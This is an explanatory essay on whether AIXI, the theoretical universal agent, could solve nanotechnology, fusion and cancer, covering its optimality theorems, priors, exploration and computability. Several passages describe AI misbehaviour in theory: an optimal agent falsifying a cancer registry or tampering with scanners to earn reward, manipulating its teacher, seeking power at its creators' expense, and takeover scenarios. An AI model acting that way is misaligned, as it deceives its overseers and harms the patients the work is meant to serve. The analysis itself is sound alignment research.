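# Would a universal intelligent agent solve nanotechnology, fusion and cancer?

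## The claim, and what a universal agent is

A universal agent is a mathematical ideal of intelligence, defined as an agent that performs as well as possible on average across every environment a computer program could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter formulated in the late 1990s by combining a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some writers treat it as a model of where AI is heading. They infer from it that a sufficiently intelligent machine could build products atom by atom, make fusion power work and cure cancer.

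The boldest wording comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment theory. According to its article *AIXI*, the agent would, to a first approximation, be able to work out "every ordinary problem that any human being or intergalactic civilization could solve". The article compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise, which is "not realistic" but is necessary for understanding messier cases. The claim therefore concerns an agent that does not exist, and it covers only "ordinary" problems, a term the article does not define. It is also only about finding solutions, so it leaves open whether working out how to build a fusion plant would lead to one being built.

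People who build AI have voiced a more practical version of the hope. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a talk on ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person. He later told the Observer that he expected AGI to master "cancer, climate change, energy, genomics" and other fields, according to an article by the journalist Hal Hodson carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Hodson's paraphrase is somewhat stronger than what Hassabis said in the interview, but Hassabis has kept the same aim. In Fortune (2026) he described DeepMind's mission as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". When asked how it was going in an interview published in June by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably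 well, perhaps". He hedges his forecasts. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* he looked ahead ten years or more to AI "potentially curing maybe all diseases" and helping with fusion, which is a weaker claim than saying AI will deliver it.

The answer also matters for catastrophic risk, because some accounts of how an AI could overpower humanity depend on the AI inventing molecular nanotechnology, or something equally decisive, before anyone could respond.

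### The agent loop

The theory starts with an agent interacting with an environment, which is whatever responds to its actions. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent acts again. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

Shane Legg, who was Hutter's doctoral student and later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with Hutter. The paper illustrates the loop with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are strongly biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and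 changes the guess.

Almost any task, including research, can be described this way. In a fusion laboratory, the actions could be magnet settings and purchase orders, and the observations could be instrument readings. Only the reward gives the agent a goal, so anyone who wants a power plant has to make the reward depend on getting one, and an agent that finds an easier way to earn the same reward will take it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours that need study. An agent could therefore be perfectly intelligent in the theory's sense without trying to cure cancer.

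### Weighting hypotheses by simplicity

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It needs starting probabilities, and it takes them from the lengths of computer programs. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who asked in the 1960s how to predict a sequence of bits that comes from an unknown computable source. The central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

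K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

The complexity K of a string x is the length ℓ of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U output x. The reference machine is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and all lengths are measured relative to it. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates the measure with the programming language C. A short line of C can print ones forever, while a program that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. A typical random string is harder to compress than either, since no program much shorter than the string itself will output it.

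Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine. No program can compute K in general, because a very short program that would eventually print x may run for so long that nobody can tell whether it ever will.

The universal prior turns complexity into a starting weight:

w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ))

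Here μ (mu) is an environment, K(μ) is the length of its shortest description in bits, and w(μ), its weight before any data arrive, is two to the power of minus K(μ). Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve preference. Every computable environment starts with a weight above zero, so the agent never rules out in advance one that may turn out to be true.

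A toy example shows how the weights change. Suppose an agent has two levers, has already pressed one, and considers only two hypotheses. Under the "random" hypothesis, any press yields a reward of one unit half of the time. Under the "switching" hypothesis, a press yields the reward whenever the agent changes levers, and never otherwise. If "random" takes 3 bits to describe and "switching" takes 5, their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or four to one in favour of "random". Now the agent keeps changing levers and gets a reward every time. Each reward had a probability of 1/2 under "random" and 1 under "switching", so each one halves the weight of "random" relative to "switching".

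| Paid switches so far | Probability of "random" | Probability of "switching" | Expected reward from switching again | Expected reward from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The two extra bits reduce the longer hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of four, and two payments are enough to offset that. A single unpaid switch would have ruled out the longer hypothesis. Legg applies the same calculation, Bayes' rule, to a coin that is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with equal starting weights. After four heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/17 and the probability that it is double-headed rises to 16/17.

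### From prediction to action

AIXI does this with every program at once, and plans on the result. Hutter gives the rule in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward, k is the present cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. Σ means "add up over all the possibilities in the brackets", max means "take the highest value", and arg max means "choose the action that gives the highest value". The last sum runs over the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Each q is a program that might be the environment, ℓ(q) is its length, and U is the reference machine.

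The rule is easiest to read from the right. It takes every program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far and would go on to produce some particular future. It weights each program by two to the power of minus its length, then multiplies that weight by the total reward in that future. The calculation then works backwards from the end of the agent's life to the present, alternating between averaging over what the environment might return and picking the best action. A chess program searches its tree of moves in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes a weighted average.

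The programs in the formula are deterministic, but they can still represent chance. A random lever corresponds to many programs, each with its own fixed list of payments, and each observation rules out about half of them, which reproduces the halving in the table. Hutter counts every program by its length, while the universal prior above counts only the shortest. This difference matters little because, as Legg explains, the two weightings agree to within a constant factor.

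The same ingredients give a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The score Υ (upsilon) of an agent π (pi) is a sum over all environments μ in the set E of computable environments. Each term is the environment's weight under the universal prior times V(π, μ), the total reward that π can expect there. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at one so that the sum stays finite. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, scores very low, below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. The crude learner scores higher because it gets some reward in many simple environments, while Deep Blue gets reward in a single complicated one. Chess takes many bits to describe and so adds little to the total, and a tumour would take far more bits and add even less.

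AIXI has the highest possible score. This is less surprising than it sounds, since Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. Independent theorems also support AIXI, but they guarantee less than the phrase "optimal agent" suggests. Hutter writes that AIXI "would be able to learn any learnable task", where "learnable" is an important qualification, and that it is more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

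### AIXI, superintelligence and present systems

Discussions of superintelligence easily confuse today's AI systems, a future machine that outdoes any team of experts, and AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that distinguish them. It is a Google DeepMind report, first published in June 2026, and Hutter and Legg are among its co-authors.

They reserve AGI for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, must outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything that people do. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Under this definition, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with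 the technology of 2010, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

That is a high bar, but meeting it might not be enough to solve cancer. More people than that have worked on cancer for much longer, though with worse coordination, and they have not solved it. An ASI that only just met the definition might do decades of such work in years and still have much left to do.

Universal AI, meaning AIXI and the theory around it, is at the top of the scale. It gets more out of a given amount of data than any ASI could, and increasingly powerful systems can approach it but never reach it. AIXI is a learning procedure that starts with no data, whereas a trained model such as Claude or Gemini has already been trained on a large part of the internet, so a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data. Genewein and colleagues note that even then, a specialised system might do better on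 a particular set of tests, and that AIXI's advantage becomes certain only as the range of tasks widens.

The paper describes present systems as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. AI has constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. The same models have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. It would take a further argument to apply the theorems about AIXI to current systems, or to draw conclusions about AIXI from what current systems have done.

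The people who developed the theory also do not draw the strong conclusion from it. Genewein and colleagues write that even if AI progresses far beyond the human level, it does not follow that ASI will certainly be able to "cure" ageing or reshape matter at will with nanobots. They list limits on any intelligence, including the speed of light, the limits of computation and the time that experiments take, but concede that it is not easy to determine from these whether a particular feat is possible. Their agnostic position differs considerably from Arbital's.

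### What would count as a solution

"Solve" needs a meaning for each of the three problems, or the claim cannot be tested.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building products with machines that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Solving it would mean having such machines reliably make a wide range of products in useful quantities, so a simulated design would not count.

Fusion power is electricity generated from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they merge. Solving it would mean running plants that deliver more electricity than they consume, year after year, at a price buyers will pay.

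Cancer is a large group of diseases in which cells multiply and spread uncontrollably. Solving it would mean preventing, curing or controlling nearly every case, at any stage and with bearable side effects, so that few people die of it.

Each definition asks for hardware that works or patients who live. AIXI's power to figure things out supplies part of that at most.

### The inference as a chain

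The argument from AIXI to a cure or a power plant depends on five steps, all of which must hold. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. If any step fails, so does this argument, but a narrower machine, or people with better tools, might still solve the problem.

1. The agent is optimal in theory. AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, and the argument needs it to do well in one of them, the world that contains tokamaks and tumours.

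2. The ideal is approximable in practice. Some program that fits on a real computer must keep enough of AIXI's ability to matter. Genewein and colleagues see a possible route in today's method of training large models to predict text, which one can view as universal prediction with limited resources, but they call the supporting arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

3. The resulting system is general enough to transfer. What it learned from text, code and games must help in research, where nobody has the answer yet and the feedback may be slow or misleading.

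4. It has enough data and computation. Hutter imagines a robot with an AIXI brain and remarks that, born with almost no knowledge of the world, it would need a teacher at first or it would simply run out of battery. AIXI does experiment when it expects the knowledge to pay, so it has a way of getting the data it lacks. The open question is how much of what fusion or oncology requires is already on record, how much a computer can calculate, and how much somebody still has to measure.

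5. It can act on matter. A design must turn into a reactor or a treatment, which takes laboratories, materials, money and the cooperation of people who own them. The writer Kevin Kelly has a name, "thinkism", for the belief that enough intelligence alone can solve practical problems, and it is here and at the fourth link that his objection bites. A drug that an AI designs in an afternoon still has to go into patients, and whether it lengthens their lives takes years to observe.

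## What the optimality theorems guarantee

The argument's first step is that AIXI is optimal in theory. The strongest theorem behind that step concerns prediction, and it is about as good as anyone could hope for. The guarantees become much weaker once the predictor has to act.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor using the universal prior makes only a limited total amount of error, even if it goes on predicting forever. For a stream of bits the bound is:

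Σ(t) E[(μₜ − ξₜ)²] ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

Here μₜ is the true probability that bit t will be a one, ξₜ (xi) is the probability the predictor gives it, and E is the average over the streams the world might produce. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true probabilities.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives a version for any finite set of symbols. The bound follows because the predictor's forecast is a weighted average over all computable hypotheses, including the true one with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The probability it assigns to any data is therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the data's probability under the true hypothesis. This means that its expected shortfall in log probability, summed over the whole stream, is at most K(μ) × ln 2. At each step, the squared error summed over both possible bits is no larger than the expected shortfall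 at that step. The errors on a one and a zero are always equal in size, so each accounts for half the total, which is why the bound is divided by 2.

Suppose the shortest program that gives the right probabilities for all of a laboratory's readings is one million bits (125 kilobytes) long. The total squared error is then at most 1,000,000 × 0.693/2, or about 347,000.

That is a remarkable guarantee for a predictor that started out knowing nothing, but it does not fix when the errors occur. A forecast of 60 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent adds only 0.01 to the total, so the bound allows about 34.7 million errors of that size. If the laboratory produces 1,000 yes-or-no results a day, 34.7 million results take 95 years. The errors may all come early, in which case the predictor soon becomes reliable, or they may be spread over centuries.

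34.7 million bits is only about four megabytes of raw data, which one large microscope image can hold. The bound counts every bit equally, so the brightness of a pixel matters as much as whether the treated mouse lived. A predictor could therefore be nearly perfect on pixels and still make many wrong predictions about which mice survive without exceeding the bound.

The bound also requires the true probabilities to be among the computable hypotheses. Hutter considers this a very weak assumption because valid physical theories can be computed to any desired precision, and true probabilities that stay close enough to a computable hypothesis add only a constant to the total.

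He also extends the theory from forecasts to decisions by applying it to gambling. A gambler who bets on the universal forecasts will approach the average profit of one who knows the true odds, and the gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds. The theorem holds because the gambler's bets don't affect the outcomes, and he sees each outcome whichever way he bet.

### Why prediction does not settle action

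A researcher is in a different position, because nobody finds out what a reactor would have done at settings that nobody tried.

AIXI follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action after any history. As it does so, its estimate of the reward that this policy will bring converges to the true value (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). No such result covers actions it doesn't take. AIXI experiments only while it believes an experiment is worth the reward it gives up, and it can stop experimenting for good.

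Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever either gives nothing until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, or never gives a reward. The agent initially assigns these two possibilities equal probability, and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. At the start, pulling the second lever once and returning to the safe one if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the second lever is worth a try. If the agent pulls it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward becomes 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, while the safe lever is still worth 0.5, so the agent stops trying and will not find out if the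 second lever starts giving rewards at step 150.

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved in papers of 2010 and 2013 that the problem is general. He showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, which would require the gap between the reward it can expect and the best reward available from the same position to shrink to zero in every computable environment. Leike's version of the proof uses a world with two actions. One gives a reward of half a unit at every step. The other leads through a corridor of steps without reward and then back to the start, and the corridor is long enough to use up almost all of the future that the agent cares about.

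After some date, the agent never enters this corridor again. If it kept entering forever, its estimate of its prospects on each entry would have to fall close to zero, because its real prospects there are close to zero and it learns the value of what it does. But the true world never drops below its starting weight in the agent's beliefs, and in that world staying out of the corridor is worth a half. The agent therefore always values its best plan at no less than half that weight, which is not close to zero and so contradicts the first estimate.

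A second world could be identical up to that date but afterwards offer the maximum reward down the corridor. The agent would see no difference, so it would forgo half the available reward forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It matters for research even though the laws of nature do not change overnight, because laboratories change, and an experiment that failed ten times with the old detector may work with the new one.

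### Priors that experience never corrects

Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, including bad ones. The choice of reference machine, which determines the prior, is fairly harmless for prediction because a different machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem can exist for AIXI.

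Their milder example is the indifference prior. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two buttons. A rigged reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a scrambling code, in which a one at place k swaps the two buttons at step k. The codes are equally long, so they get equal weight, and averaged over all of them, both buttons do the same thing. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends on how its programmer breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this is unnatural. Every program on the rigged machine is longer than m bits, and the construction fails for an agent that lives longer. Solomonoff's predictor has a related weakness. In a deterministic world, it makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that generates the data, but this bound guarantees nothing when the data stream is shorter than the program.

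The dogmatic prior is more troubling. It can be built around any computable policy, such as the routine of a materials laboratory that tests its samples at room temperature and never heats one. It includes a punishment hypothesis, under which the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this hypothesis a starting weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all computable hypotheses a weight of ε/2, where ε (epsilon) is a small number. It is still a legitimate universal prior because every computable hypothesis keeps some weight.

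With ε = 0.05, the odds of the punishment hypothesis are twenty to one in favour, so its probability is 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. Suppose the routine earns 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that in a normal world heating a sample would bring the maximum reward from then on.

| Hypothesis | Share of the weight | Value of the routine | Value of heating a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.952 | 0.30 | 0 |
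| Ordinary mixture | 0.048 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.048 |

The agent keeps to the routine however many routine tests it runs. In the earlier example with two levers, each payment shifted the odds because the two hypotheses had given it different probabilities. Here the hypotheses agree about everything that happens while no sample gets hot, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. After ten million room-temperature tests, the punishment hypothesis still has 95 per cent of the weight. Only heating a sample could refute it, and the agent has no reason to do that unless the reward it expects from the routine falls to about 5 per cent of the maximum, because until then it has too much to lose.

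A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a bad policy. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which AIXI predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. They also show that an AIXI built on one reference machine can come close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score on another, and that on a suitable reference machine, the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

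Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee does not depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it, even one that always presses the same button. Suppose a rival did beat some policy in this sense. The two must choose different actions after some history. Construct an environment that replays that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and no reward forever if it takes the rival's. This environment is computable because its program has to store only a finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and they exist for every policy.

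That leaves optimality on average, the sense in which Genewein and colleagues call AIXI optimal. Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but Leike replies that, until someone finds new arguments, AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior. If he is right, the claim that AIXI would find a cure for cancer has no definite meaning until someone specifies the reference machine.

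### Exploration and its price

An obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount from an experiment. The threshold falls over time. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The true hypothesis never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps returning to it and learns how well the best policy for the real world would do. Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal on average, whatever the reference machine.

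Neither agent is guaranteed to perform well by any particular time. An asymptotically optimal agent can fail for any finite period, and Leike writes that it can be "arbitrarily lazy" for that long. He adds that precise rates of convergence cannot be obtained in a setting this general without further assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, a more recent agent with the same limitation. AIQI estimates the value of actions directly instead of first modelling the environment, and the paper proves that it comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run.

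The exploration is also dangerous. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action is equally bad counts as optimal. An agent with this guarantee also cannot avoid all possible traps, since any of them might lead to something valuable.

Cohen and colleagues formalized this worry as a theorem. They assume that no course of action in the true environment makes rewards approach the maximum and stay there. Under that assumption, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense will, with probability 1, make any given event either happen or become permanently inaccessible. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If even that has become inaccessible, they consider the agent so limited in what it can do that they call it incapacitated.

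The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often. If it tried one only finitely often, there would be a computable world that matches all its experience so far and in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it has to make the attempt. It would, for example, have to jump from a height to test whether it could fly. If some sequence of actions has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, and that chance keeps falling as the attempts continue.

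The theorem also applies to welcome events. If the event "the instruments register a cure" remains within reach, this agent will eventually bring it about. This is perhaps the closest the theory comes to supporting the claim about cancer, but it is not very close, because the theorem doesn't specify the order of events, and a cure is no longer possible if the agent destroys itself or its laboratory first.

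Mistakes are easier to recover from in much laboratory work. Ruining a sample, for example, sets the work back a morning. Leike shows that if the environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes, and the agent discounts the future suitably, asymptotic optimality means that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. This result applies to a good deal of chemistry, but not to work where a mistake could release a pathogen or kill a patient.

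Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so, and the probability of a handover falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In their test in a simple environment with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But if the mentor is an oncologist, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as that oncologist.

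### Natural machines and prior data

One might object that all this is contrived, since nobody would build an AIXI on a rigged machine. On this view, bad hypotheses would start with tiny weights on a natural machine, and a large body of data would remove their remaining influence.

"Natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank reference machines by how easily they simulate one another, hoping that the ranking would settle into a stable distribution, but he found that no such distribution exists. Another idea is to admit a machine only if it and a standard machine can each simulate the other using a short translation program. The dogmatic machine would probably pass this test. By Leike and Hutter's figures, with ε = 0.05 it needs only 5 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the translation takes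 roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the standard machine, the routine and the number 0.05, and "never heat a sample" is a short routine. Leike and Hutter also point out that the test only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine.

Still, the reply is a good answer to the dogmatic prior. On a machine that nobody has rigged, a clause that punishes one agent for one kind of experiment takes extra bits to write. If it takes 40, the punishment hypothesis starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the same world without the clause. The agent's routine never tests the hypothesis, so its relative weight stays that small and it does no harm. An engineer would have to be very unlucky to end up with the 95 per cent version by accident. But the reply doesn't answer Orseau's result, which requires no rigging. Under any universal prior, AIXI at some point stops trying actions that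 might have brought more reward.

Data also help, up to a point. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. An older theorem of Hutter's, often misread, gives this some support. As Leike explains it, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if its history comes from a policy that explored enough, so in principle the agent doesn't have to do the exploring itself.

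However, records of other people's experiments are not quite a history of that kind. Genewein and colleagues note that observations of other people's actions can lack the causal information needed to learn to make decisions. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their fitter patients, the records will show that patients on the drug lived longer, whether or not it works. The records also lack results from experiments that nobody has run, which are the ones most likely to be needed for a new cure or reactor.

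### Agents inside their own world

All these theorems assume the agent is outside the world it studies. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI or another agent like it. A real research system would share its laboratory, budget and field with people and other systems that try to predict what it will do.

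*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) rebuilds the theory to allow for this. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own next action along with the next observation. For this to work, the true universe, including all its agents, must be among the hypotheses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because each agent's predictions depend on the others' predictions. The paper meets it by giving every program access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what such programs will do. The agents' predictions of what they actually encounter then converge to the truth.

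The problem of the untried action remains, however. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for embedded agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, some reference machine and some computable environment exist in which the agent never settles on its best response, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. Their construction uses Leike and Hutter's dogmatic beliefs. The result also covers Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour, refuting its inventors' conjecture that only exotic cases would cause problems. Agents whose planning horizon grows without limit do settle into an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

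### From the problem to the reward

Even if none of this mattered and an agent reached the highest reward available in the real world, somebody would still have had to turn "cure cancer" into a reward. The obvious candidates are statistics. For example, the agent could receive more reward as the number of cancer deaths in a national registry falls. A cure would lower that number, but so would a change in how hospitals fill in death certificates.

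The theory ranks curing cancer and falsifying the registry equally if they bring the same total reward, but in practice they would not. Suppose each month's reward counts for 99 per cent as much as the previous month's, and the reward is zero until the registry shows no cancer deaths and at its maximum from then on. If falsifying the registry works at once, it is worth 1. Twenty years of honest research followed by a complete cure is worth 0.99^240, or about 0.09. An optimal agent that can do either will falsify the registry. Better learning does not help, because the theorems cover learning about registries as well as tumours.

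Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They therefore replace the reward with a utility function, which the designer can choose within limits and which assigns a value to the agent's entire history of actions and observations. Some utility functions allow no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a certain button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens very late can change the value only slightly, and they prove that an optimal policy then exists.

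The designer must also decide how to value a history that breaks off. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can remove them all. This is usually interpreted as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop predicting when the agent dies. They explore treating the stop as ignorance instead, with an agent that assumes the worst continuation. They call their analysis exploratory and warn that objective optimality guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

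A free choice of utility function narrows the gap between the signal and the cure, because the designer can take many kinds of evidence into account over any length of time. The gap remains because the function's input is the agent's actions and observations, not the patients' actual condition. If the function assigns maximum utility to any history in which every scan comes back clear, an agent that tampered with the scanners scores as highly as one that cured the patients.

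## From the incomputable ideal to programs that run

AIXI is incomputable for the same reason Kolmogorov complexity is. Its formula sums the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's history, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

A computer can still approach AIXI by repeatedly revising its guess at the best action. In each round, it runs every program a little longer, adds the weight of any that has now reproduced the history, and recalculates the best action. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, which means that guesses of this kind eventually stop changing. Meulemans and colleagues note that for an agent with no fixed lifetime, this holds if the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best. But the computer cannot tell when its guesses have stopped changing,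 so an agent that has to act today cannot wait for the final one.

Planning would take too much computation even if someone supplied the weights. With four possible actions and ten possible responses to each, looking twenty steps ahead means comparing 40^20 futures, or about 10^32. The claim about fusion and cancer therefore requires a version of the theory whose calculations can be completed.

### Searching through all programs

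The oldest candidate is Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It takes a problem together with a checker, a program that recognises a correct answer. It runs all programs side by side, halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length, checks every output, and stops at the first correct one. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the cost:

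T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

Here A is the best solver for this kind of problem, ℓ(A) is its length in bits, T_A(x) is the time it takes on problem x, and T_U(x) is the time the search takes. The factor 2^ℓ(A) does not grow with the size of the problem, which is remarkable for a method that uses no knowledge of the subject, but it is enormous. If the best solver is 100 bits long, about 13 characters of text, and takes a microsecond, the bound is 4 × 10^16 years, or about three million times the age of the universe.

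Solomonoff saw in the 1980s that experience could reduce this factor. A searcher that has solved related problems can give short codes to the pieces it reuses. If that shortens the 100-bit solver to 40 bits, the bound falls to 13 days. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver of 2004, which Hutter calls the first practical implementation of universal search, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can halve the search time. Records of old reactors would therefore speed up the search for a new one to the extent that they contain parts of the answer.

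The search also needs a checker that a computer can run. Proof checkers and software tests qualify, but the final check on a cancer drug is a clinical trial. Levin search would need to run a trial on the output of every program. Achille and Soatto concede that their setting is narrow, since most real problems also involve learning what counts as a good answer.

Hutter's fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems, from 2002, replaces Levin's multiplying factor with a much smaller one and a fixed overhead. It takes a formal specification, such as a slow program that is certain to give the right answer, and a particular case to solve. It then does three jobs at once:

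- It searches through all possible proofs for any that show that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time.
- It works out what those time limits come to for the case at hand.
- It runs whichever program has the best limit so far.

The total running time is at most about five times that of the fastest program with such a proof, plus the time needed to evaluate that program's time limit and to find the proof.

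Hutter developed the algorithm in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber explains it with the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. If some method solves the problem for n cities in n^5 steps, Hutter's algorithm will also need on the order of n^5 steps, plus a constant, without being given that method. The constant matters less as the number of cities grows.

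The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest suitable proof takes 1,000 bits, about as much as two lines of print, there are some 10^301 strings of that length to search. Schmidhuber admits that for the problems people usually want to solve, "we cannot ignore this constant overhead". He says almost all problems are large enough for the overhead not to matter, but only because problems can be of any size. He accepted his interviewer's point that the "small" problems, where it does matter, include many that look hopelessly large to people. Because of this overhead, his group also worked on neural networks, which have no proof of optimality but are far more practical.

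His remark is a strong reason not to use such theorems to predict a cure. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but the human body has a fixed size. "Cure cancer" is also not a formal specification, so Hutter's algorithm could at best help with intermediate calculations, such as ones about molecules.

### AIXItl and its bill

Schmidhuber writes in *Goedel Machines* that AIXI's intractability motivated both Hutter's fast algorithm and AIXItl, a version of AIXI in which the designer limits each program to l bits and t computing steps per cycle. Before it acts, AIXItl searches through proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will get. In each cycle, it runs all the programs it found, and each returns an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, so without the proofs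 it would always follow a program that returned an enormous number.

AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates come with such a proof. Apart from the initial search for proofs, the cost per action grows as:

t × 2^l

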